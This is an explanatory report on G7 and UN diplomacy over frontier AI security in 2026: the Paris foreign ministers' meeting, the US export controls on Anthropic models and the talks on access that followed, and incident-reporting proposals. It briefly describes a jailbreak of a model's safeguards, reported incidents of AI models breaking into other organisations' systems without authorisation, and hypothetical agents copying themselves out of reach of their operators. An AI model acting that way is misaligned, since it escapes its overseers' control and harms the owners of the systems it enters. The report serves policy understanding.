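# The G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris on frontier AI and international security, November 2026

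## The Paris meeting and how the G7 works

The foreign ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026 under France's presidency. The wars in Ukraine and Iran took up most of the two days. The programme also included a working session on artificial intelligence. France invited several partner countries to parts of the talks.

Two texts with similar names came out of those days. The seven ministers and the European Union's foreign policy chief agreed on the joint declaration, which covers Ukraine, the Middle East, AI and many other matters. Nine governments and nine companies signed a separate document, the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, on 9 November. The joint declaration has two official titles. The British foreign ministry, the FCDO, calls it the *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris*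 (2026), and Global Affairs Canada calls it the *Joint statement following the G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Paris* (2026).

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. The model behind the newest version of ChatGPT is an example. A program that only reads number plates does not qualify, however well it works, because it is not general-purpose. A model stops counting as frontier AI once enough better models exist.

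Governments worry that such systems could threaten security in two ways. The first is misuse, in which people use an AI system for attacks or crimes. For example, a gang might have a chatbot write software that locks a hospital's computers until the hospital pays a ransom. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, an AI agent that a company has set to test its network overnight might copy itself to outside machines so that it can keep working. Engineers could switch off the original in the morning but be unable to reach the copies.

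The difference matters for diplomats because foreign ministries have tools, such as sanctions, to use against the person, gang or state behind misuse. In the second example nobody meant any harm, so there may be nobody to sanction.

### Presidency, tracks and texts

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The group began with a meeting of six countries at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975, after the first oil crisis. It has no treaty, and its texts are not legally binding. Their value depends on whether governments later carry out at home what their ministers agreed to.

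The presidency passes to another member each year. Canada held it in 2025 and handed it to France for 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *G7 Canada* (2025). Hessoun (2026) reports in *Ormuz, Ukraine, ONU, IA*, an article for the Beninese newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune, that the United States takes over in 2027. The presiding country sets the agenda, chooses the venue and decides which outsiders to invite. The part of a meeting that these guests join is called a G7+ session.

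France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, presented his priorities to his G7 colleagues in February, at an informal meeting held alongside the Munich Security Conference. The French Foreign Ministry's *G7 Foreign Ministers’ meeting on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference* (2026) lists the large imbalances in the world economy and a new model for international partnerships, but not AI.

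G7 leaders hold a summit once a year, and ministers work below them in separate tracks. Foreign, digital and finance ministers each have their own track, with its own meetings and texts. A subject can therefore advance in one track for years and get little attention in another, which is roughly what happened with AI.

*Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026), a press kit from the French Foreign Ministry, sets out the ministers' calendar for 2026. After meeting informally in Munich, the ministers held their first formal meeting on 26 and 27 March at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay, an old monastery south-west of Paris. The leaders' summit followed in Évian from 15 to 17 June, and the ministers met informally again at the UN in September. The November meeting was their second formal one, intended to review what expert groups had done during the year. France then had about seven weeks of its presidency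 left.

All G7 members have to agree on the wording of a joint declaration, so a single government can keep a sentence out. Members often accept less clear wording to reach that agreement. A chair's statement is the host's own account, which the other members have not adopted line by line. A bold sentence in a chair's statement is therefore evidence of what the host thinks, while the same sentence in a joint declaration would show that even the least willing member could accept it.

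The Paris text's passage on the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane that Iran has obstructed, is a good example. The ministers first underscored the importance of the US military's mine clearance and escorts there. In the next sentence they recognised that an independent initiative led by France and Britain "can play an important role" as well. Washington and the Europeans each got a sentence, and it is unclear which of the two missions the seven would rather rely on.

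### The declaration that France had not expected

On the morning the meeting opened, no joint communiqué was expected. Lee (2026), in *Rubio will discuss Iran, Ukraine, AI and more with G7 allies*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that the French had already signalled that the ministers would not produce one. The foreign ministers of the larger G20 had met in Atlanta just over a week earlier and reached little consensus on anything major.

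It also fitted what happened in March. Before the Vaux-de-Cernay meeting, officials gave up on an all-encompassing final communiqué to avoid open tensions, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, *G7 allies meet against backdrop of wars in Ukraine and Iran* (2026). The ministers settled for a narrower statement on Iran, calling for the protection of civilians and civilian energy infrastructure. The French Foreign Ministry described the rest of the talks in its own communiqué, *Foreign Ministers’ Meeting of G7 Member States at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay* (2026).

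After the talks ended on 10 November, Barrot told the press that the ministers had adopted a 12-page statement, according to Jiji Press's *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine* (2026). The text was still not public late that night. It came out the next day, according to AFP's *Le G7 appelle à répondre aux besoins de financement de l’Ukraine* (2026).

Neither Jiji nor AFP gave a reason for the turnaround, so any explanation is a guess. The French may have kept expectations low after March and then found that the drafting went better than expected. A less convincing explanation is that "communiqué" meant something grander to them than "declaration", since the 12-page text covers subjects from Ukraine to Venezuela and is about as comprehensive as such documents get.

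### From Marseille to Paris

Until a few days before the meeting, the ministers were due to gather in Marseille. Geay (2026), in *Pourquoi Marseille accueille le G7 des ministres des Affaires étrangères en novembre?*, still described that plan on 4 November. The planned venue was the Palais du Pharo, a nineteenth-century palace overlooking the port. It suited the heavy security and one of France's projects for the year, a network of ports against drug trafficking. The G7 had created the network at Évian in June, and it was to hold its first meeting in Marseille at the same time.

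On 5 November Teraz.sk's *Zasadnutie ministrov G7 sa presunulo z Marseille do Paríža* (2026), from Slovakia's news agency, reported that the meeting had moved from Marseille to Paris. The reason is less clear. Panagiotopoulou's headline in *Γαλλία* (2026), for the Greek site iefimerida, attributed the move to mass protests. EconoTimes' *Anita Anand to Lead G7 Talks on Russia’s War on Ukraine* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report, mentioned only that the meeting would now coincide with the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Protests may well have prompted the move, but they cannot fully explain it, since Lee reported major protests in Paris as well.

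The talks took place at the Quai d'Orsay, the French foreign ministry's headquarters. AFP's *Les ministres du G7 réunis en France sur fond de tensions* (2026) predicted that the Middle East would be the main subject, as it had been in March, and that Ukraine would be the other major one.

The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February without the approval of America's allies. According to AFP, Washington had been isolated within the G7 ever since. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so disruption there had pushed up energy prices everywhere. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, asked the other ministers to help protect shipping. Hessoun reports that Rubio said on 10 November he had not received a response.

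Ukraine was an awkward subject for a different reason, because Russian and Ukrainian officials were holding American-mediated talks in Abu Dhabi the same week. Both the Europeans and Kyiv feared a settlement would be made without their agreement. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, joined the session on Ukraine on the second day. Before he left for the meeting, he had warned that nobody had the right to decide his country's fate behind its back.

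President Trump's party had just lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, and the allies also wanted to know whether his foreign policy would change. Rubio told reporters that the president would remain the main factor in US foreign policy. Boursorama's *Au G7 à Paris, le ton se veut conciliant* (2026) described the tone on the first day as conciliatory, though the ministers did not hide their disagreements. AFP's *G7 Ministers Meet on Efforts to End Ukraine Conflict* (2026) called their preoccupations "strikingly similar" to those of March.

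### AI's share of the programme

AI was the main new item in November, with a working session to itself. In March the ministers had held six working sessions, on global governance, reconstruction, cross-cutting threats, Ukraine, Iran, and peace and security. None had AI in its title, and the communiqué the French Foreign Ministry issued afterwards does not mention it. Geay, writing when Marseille was still the venue, placed the AI session just before a report on the ports network, and added that AI might help control ports by scanning cargo ships.

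AI had only one session, and the governments' previews also gave it a modest place. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Overcoming global challenges with strong partners*, published the day the meeting opened, put Russia's war at the top of the agenda and the Middle East next, then added that the ministers would also discuss the effects of AI on peace and security. Canada gave AI more prominence, listing it with Ukraine, Haiti and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks). Lee also counted AI among the main topics, along with the two wars and energy.

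AI was easy to miss in accounts published after the meeting. Alwihda Info's *Crises mondiales* (2026), a short summary of the joint declaration, covers Ukraine, the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific, Sudan, Haiti, Cuba, Venezuela, UN reform, food security, drug smuggling and critical minerals. It does not mention AI. Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, brought up technology at his press conference, but the example Jiji reported was North Korea's suspected use of stolen crypto assets to pay for its weapons programmes.

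After the meeting, the US State Department listed five American priorities, with AI last. It called for an innovation-first approach to "superintelligence" but, as Hessoun points out, did not explain what this would involve. "Superintelligence" normally means AI far beyond human ability, but an American executive order of 29 September 2026 had directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

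Rubio and the other foreign ministers held one session on AI at a meeting where they also had two wars to argue about. Whatever the joint declaration says about AI probably comes more from wording that officials prepared in advance than from debate among the ministers.

Still, compare the year before. The G7 foreign ministers met in Canada's Niagara region on 11 and 12 November 2025, and Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement of G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in the Niagara Region* (2025) has nine headings:

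- Ukraine
- the Middle East
- the Indo-Pacific
- Haiti
- Sudan
- the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo
- migration
- maritime security
- economic resilience, energy security and critical minerals

AI appears under none of them. The closest topics were North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, about which the ministers expressed concern in one sentence, and supply chains for critical minerals, which got some paragraphs. The ministers also had guests from seven countries, but their discussions with them were about shipping, minerals, economic resilience and energy.

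The comparison needs some care because the Niagara statement is three pages long and the Paris one twelve, which left more room for secondary subjects. The G7 as a whole was also already working on AI. Since 2023 it has run the Hiroshima AI Process, under which AI developers report voluntarily on how they follow a code of conduct. The new development in Paris was that foreign ministers, whose statements deal mostly with wars, sanctions and shipping lanes, took up AI as a question of peace and security.

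They seem to have done so quite late in the French presidency, because AI was missing from the priorities Barrot presented in Munich and from the March session titles. Hessoun describes AI safety's place on the programme as continuing work that began at the Évian summit in June.

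## The Évian summit and the dispute over access to American models, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met in Évian, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two AI models from Anthropic, an American company. Within hours, the models were unavailable worldwide. The order overshadowed the leaders' discussion of AI on Wednesday 17 June with the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic.

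One of the models, Claude Fable 5, was on sale to the general public. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was known for finding flaws in computer code, a skill that helps both a water company and a criminal find holes in the company's systems. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries. Some of them ran healthcare, power or water services and used it to scan their own networks.

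### What the order required

Reports differ on whether Washington ordered Anthropic to withdraw the models or only to block foreign nationals from using them. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the government ordered the company to suspend them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covers only access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

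Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it required Anthropic to obtain a government licence before a foreign national could use either model. Without a licence, this amounted to a ban. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by withdrawing the models worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, which a customer's address does not show.

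The narrower order was arguably worse for the allies than a recall for everybody on safety grounds would have been, because a recall would have cut off Americans too. Washington based access on citizenship and permanent residence, which put British and German users in the same category as Russian ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had even helped Anthropic probe Fable's safeguards before the launch.

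### How an export control can reach a model on a server

Anthropic's customers never received a copy of Fable. The model ran on the company's servers, and users sent it text over the internet and got text back. As Tech Policy Press describes such services, access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the United States. Export law can still reach the user, by these steps:

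1. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods. "Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as the design of a radar.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas hands controlled plans to a Brazilian colleague, she has exported them to Brazil.
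3. The Commerce Department can tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
4. The letter to Anthropic required a licence both for sending the two models abroad and for releasing them to a foreign national. If replying to a prompt counts as a release, Anthropic needs a licence for every foreign user, even one in New York.

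Rozenshtein considers this the first time the United States enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He finds the legal basis plausible, but it is far from clear that a reply to a prompt counts as a "release". The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that it does not. The department has traditionally taken "release" to mean handing over the thing itself, such as a program's source code, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable users never see the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

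The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Access alone therefore leaks some of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not count handing over the finished program as a deemed export.

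The letter was also odd because the department cited a provision about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the requirement to foreigners from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The legal doubts made no difference to users on the evening of 12 June, because Anthropic complied with the order before objecting to it.

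### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government cited national security, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

Rozenshtein sets out the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and it refused. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

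Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company also conceded that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. But barring foreigners fitted the government's explanation badly, because American criminals could still have used the jailbreak. Officials also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable skills. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left" company, and his defence secretary celebrated the order. Politics may have influenced the decision, even if the worry about the jailbreak was genuine.

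### The dinner and the lunch

At the summit's opening dinner on Monday 15 June, representatives of several allied countries discussed wider access with the Americans, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department had sent the letter. Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that the idea was to let "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. The Financial Times was the first to report the talks.

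It is not clear who thought of the scheme. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes it as an idea put to Lutnick in direct reaction to the order, so it looks more like a request from the allies than an American offer. President Emmanuel Macron was its most visible advocate. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led the talks on it and discussed options with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a White House official replied only that the US president's team had an open line to its allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

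The diplomats did not explain what a partner would have to do to qualify, or whether Washington could later drop one. The best hint of the conditions came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, quoted in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). After the lunch on Wednesday 17 June, he told reporters that governments and companies had discussed a US-led forum of democratic countries for AI safety standards, and that creating such standards would be a "pathway" to continued access. Quartz (2026), citing people familiar with the discussions, reports that Amodei's priorities included joint restrictions on selling chips to China and common rules on who may use the strongest models. These were the companies' ideas, however, and Lutnick may have had other conditions in mind.

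According to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, the lunch was only the second time that G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei and the heads of smaller firms such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere also attended, as did Marco Rubio, who would represent the United States in Paris five months later.

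In a speech reported by Reuters, Altman urged the leaders to set the rules themselves and told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He wanted an international forum to set standards for testing models and provide impartial analysis of their risks. Amodei and Hassabis asked for a coalition under American leadership. Canada was receptive, but no binding commitments followed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told AP that the consensus was "we need something", and the lunch probably produced little agreement beyond that.

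### What the leaders put in writing

News agencies disagreed about whether the summit produced an agreed text on AI. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed access and common principles but did not agree on a joint declaration. Reuters reported a joint statement in which the leaders assigned AI tasks to finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts.

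The texts support both reports, since AI had no declaration of its own but was covered in an agreed text. At his closing press conference, published in English as *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. Their subjects include cancer, Ebola, migrant smuggling and critical minerals, and none has AI in its title. But one of them, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), contains a paragraph on frontier AI.

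In that paragraph the leaders made three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and consider what it means for productivity and jobs. They were to do so with financial supervisors, financial institutions and tech companies.
- The G7 cyber expert group should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate".
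- Cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups should talk to each other more.

In this paragraph the leaders asked the finance ministers only for more discussion and set no deadline, although Reuters wrote that the officials would assess the effects of frontier models. It does not deal with access to models, trusted partners or common safety standards, the subjects that had dominated the talks, and it contains no task for foreign ministers. In a passage on energy and fertiliser supplies in the same statement, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". This came five days after the Commerce Department's letter, but given the context it was hardly a rebuke to Washington.

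Bitter also says the leaders agreed to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and develop common standards for assessing AI models and "algorithmic systems". He does not name the text he is drawing on, and the words are not in the growth statement. They may come from the leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, where algorithms were an obvious subject. If so, they are more about protecting children than about the security of frontier models.

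### Macron's platform

Macron went further than what the leaders had put in writing. He told the press that over the coming months a number of democracies would build "a platform for discussion and cooperation" on the risks of AI. They would set common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity and security more broadly. Ministers were to meet in September to finalise the work. He argued that democracies had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and dangerous individuals, and that they could not do so by refusing to cooperate with one another.

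He added that this was "exactly what we have agreed upon". The growth statement does not mention a platform, so this is the host's account of a conversation and deserves the same caution as a chair's statement. Lehane's description of the lunch supports part of it, because he also heard growing agreement on a forum of democracies. But in his version the United States would lead, and the forum's standards would help members keep their access. Macron did not mention an American lead at his press conference. The Europeans would help decide what counts as safe on a platform of equals, but if Washington were in charge, they might mostly be qualifying for access to American models.

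### Dependence and security

Europeans were already worried about depending on American AI before the order. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Washington showed that it could cut off access to two of the best American models without warning, for allies as well as adversaries. The National (2026) reported in August that between 70 and 80 per cent of Europeans use American AI models. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told AP that the order showed how countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position". Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies went further in Fortune (2026), saying that Washington was beginning an era of weaponising American AI against its traditional allies.

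Europe also had a security argument. Foreign organisations were using Mythos for defence, so a hospital that lost access stopped finding flaws in its own systems, while attackers could keep looking for them with other tools. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that the European and American financial systems are interconnected. A weakness in a European bank can therefore cause problems in the United States.

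Macron appealed mainly to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Some buyers have an alternative in Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No government can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own computers. Lawfare cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These models are also much cheaper, however, so the figures do not show that fear of a cut-off made anyone switch.

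The American case rests on how much damage one failure could do. If the safeguards of a model like Mythos failed, a hostile state or gang could use it to attack fragile banks and power grids, and closing the account afterwards would not undo the attack. Anyone can hold an account in Paris, and a company that cannot tell its users' nationality is unlikely to know which of them work for a foreign intelligence service. On this view, wrongly leaving a model open could do far more harm than the few weeks of inconvenience caused by wrongly closing one.

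European leaders partly accepted this. Reuters reported that von der Leyen praised American caution and compared it with testing planes before flying them. Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). Uljan Sharka, an executive at the Italian company Domyn, did not blame Trump. He said Anthropic's advertising of how well its models found vulnerabilities had pushed the government into acting.

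The American case is weakest in its use of nationality as the test, which shut out the vetted operator of a foreign power grid and let in any US citizen. A trusted partners scheme would have dealt with that fairly well, since both governments would have checked users such as hospitals instead of admitting anonymous accounts. It would have done much less to reduce dependence on the United States, because Washington would still have decided who counted as trusted and could presumably have reversed its decisions.

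### What had become of the plans by November

Macron said at the summit that he expected progress on access within weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again on 1 July. It is hard to tell how much the summit contributed to this, since Anthropic and the government had both signalled from the start that they wanted a quick settlement. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

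No government seems to have announced a formal trusted partners scheme by November. Foreign access to Mythos resumed through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's own programme for selected organisations, which the company had planned to extend to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. On 1 July the European Commission was still asking to join and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Companies and institutions could become partners one at a time if Anthropic invited them and the US government did not object. Allied governments got no guarantee of access, and American policy on who may use new models kept changing after that.

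The Europeans meanwhile funded alternatives. In July the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, with €10 billion of public funding. Macron had promised at Évian to invest more in French AI in case cooperation failed. On 2 December the Élysée announced a public-private programme for European research into "sovereign" AI (*L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026).

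The platform is easier to trace in later documents. On 9 November the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which appears to be the Paris Declaration under another title. Its signatories list "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts that helped prepare for it. They also commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which is close to the common standards Macron had wanted in June. But he had spoken of a platform among democracies, and half of the eighteen signatories in Paris were companies.

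## The digital ministers and the UN Security Council, May to October 2026

The G7's digital ministers took up AI security before the leaders or the foreign ministers did. They met in Paris on 29 May, a little over two weeks before the Évian summit, and again online on 20 October. They did not mention loss of control in May, but it was among the first risks they discussed in October. Between the two meetings, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and France took the subject to the UN Security Council.

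### The declaration of 29 May

The *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) is four pages long, and about one page is on AI security. It also covers AI adoption by small firms, the energy and resources that computing consumes, and the protection of minors online.

The ministers dealt with the risks of AI in two sentences. They recognised first that AI systems may carry risks because of, for example, "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities", and second that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Such lists normally include nuclear weapons, but the ministers left them out and gave no reason.

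"Design flaws" could at a stretch include an AI agent that ignores its operators' instructions, but the phrase better describes a medical chatbot that mixes up milligrams and micrograms. AI agents appear only once in the declaration, in the chapter on energy and resources, where the ministers noted a French policy paper about them. The ministers used the word "safe" only about minors online, and wanted AI itself to be "secure, responsible and trustworthy".

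The digital ministers called for "a pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks" without defining it, but the rest of the passage suggests what they meant. They imposed no new duties on developers, praised the Hiroshima AI Process's voluntary reporting framework, and promised to discuss making different methods of assessing AI risks easier to compare.

The ministers reasoned that security builds trust and that trust leads people to adopt AI. A hospital will not buy a diagnostic system that might leak its patients' records, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the leak. This incentive works for harms that the customer notices, but much less well for biological weapons, because the hospital would have no reason to cancel its contract if someone elsewhere used the same model to grow a pathogen. The ministers named both kinds of harm and recommended the same approach to each.

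### The chair's statement of 20 October

France's minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the October meeting to follow up on the May meeting and the Évian summit. This time France published a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models, and the ministers did not issue a declaration. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation of the statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026), an article for a Japanese news site, describes the translation in detail.

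The statement opens with the same benefits as the May declaration, in nearly the same order: productivity, public services, science and healthcare. The French seem to have started from the agreed text, but they changed the passage on risk, which now groups cybersecurity problems with unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. Misuse by malicious actors is a second category, which covers the same fields as in May and again omits nuclear weapons.

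The ministers discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce these risks at every stage of a model's development, including before its release. The period before release matters a great deal for loss of control, because a model can escape from a test on the developer's own computers months before any customer sees it. A government that monitors only products on the market would learn of the escape too late.

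They also discussed incidents. According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents, and to sharing information about them. "Convergent" is weaker than "common", since each government can keep its own rules as long as those rules become more alike. If Britain counted every case in which a model reached the internet without permission, while Italy counted only cases that caused damage, officials in Rome might not know how to interpret an early British warning.

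Most of the statement is similarly cautious. It describes measures that developers "could" take and voluntary cooperation with them. For the practical work, it points to existing bodies such as the OECD, international standards organisations and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it also lists the Hiroshima AI Process. Akinai points out that relying on existing work suited Japan, which started the Hiroshima process and can bring it into any such arrangement. A new organisation would have reopened the question of who designs and leads it.

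In the statement, the French presidency, rather than the ministers together, recognised that frontier models cross borders and that their opportunities and risks are therefore inherently global. Three weeks later an almost identical sentence appeared in the Paris Declaration, which the United States did not sign (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The Americans may have objected to the sentence in October because calling the risks global supports the case for global rules. That is a guess, but it would fit what they had told the Security Council in September.

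### Four channels and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group

The members also considered how to coordinate better within the G7. One option was a dedicated high-level group to connect the different tracks, including during a serious, fast-moving incident involving a frontier model. They did not decide to create it.

The need for such a group is clearer from a footnote, in which the French listed four existing G7 channels:

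- **The Digital and Technology Working Group** belongs to the digital ministers' own track.
- **The Cybersecurity Working Group** consists of national cybersecurity agencies. Its subjects for 2026 included AI and encryption that can withstand quantum computers.
- **The Cyber Expert Group** consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors, and reports through the finance track. It published a statement on AI in October 2025, in which, as HM Treasury (2025) summarises it, the group encouraged governments to monitor the technology and deal with new cyber risks early.
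- **The Ise-Shima Cyber Group** belongs to the foreign ministers' track.

Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Japanese bank. Japan's financial supervisors would raise it in the Cyber Expert Group and its cybersecurity agency in the Cybersecurity Working Group, while the officials who deal with the developer would probably sit in the digital group. Each would know part of what happened. The Japanese foreign ministry would want to know whether it was American espionage.

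That last question is for the Ise-Shima Cyber Group. G7 leaders created the group at their 2016 summit in Ise-Shima, Japan, and diplomats use it to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace and how to respond when one of them attacks. The group gave the foreign ministries a part in AI security before they put the subject on their own programme in Paris.

Even after a loss of control, when there may be nobody to sanction, someone has to convince the other government that the intrusion was an accident. A phone call would probably be enough between the United States and Japan. It would be much harder between the United States and China, which has no seat in any of the four groups.

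A high-level group would help if its members could reach one another quickly and had the authority to act. Senior officials who met twice a year would add little except a fifth channel. Akinai notes that Japan would have to settle in advance which ministries take part, because several of them handle the subject, and the other members presumably have the same problem.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

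On 21 September, a month before the digital ministers' online meeting, a different group of governments asked for more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. Its 22 signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Norway, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The signatories referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

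They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. The evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
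3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, which might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen.

The signatories addressed the first request to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory for every company, and the signatories did not promise to do so. In the third request, they asked UN members only to explore an institution, which is fairly easy to agree to.

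Only two of the seven G7 countries, Canada and Germany, were on the Call's list on 21 September. The five permanent members of the Security Council were all absent, including the United States and China, where companies build the strongest models. The Call remained open for others to join. Five of the nine governments that later signed the Paris Declaration were already on the list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

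France's absence was odd enough to make the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France probably did not disagree with the content, since four days later Macron called for an "international organisation" on AI in a joint appearance with Pope Leo XIV, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). France may have preferred its own initiative, as it had a Security Council meeting on AI planned for 23 September.

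### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Council's rotating presidency that month, and Barrot chaired the meeting. In an essay published in October, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), he wrote that he had called it because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused serious accidents over the summer, although both companies had promised to secure their models better. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's infrastructure without authorisation. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

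Barrot invited the heads of all three companies. The fourth speaker was Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what three of the four asked for:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports.
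- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, and for fast incident reporting. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of power grids and similar systems could warn one another.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to test models and verify the results.

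Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Bengio's licensing proposal is a stricter version of this idea, because a licensing authority could examine the evidence and refuse, whereas Altman's principle would let a company judge its own evidence. Incident reporting was less contentious. Bengio and Altman both asked for it, as the signatories of the Call had two days earlier, and the chair's statement of 20 October preserved it better than any other request.

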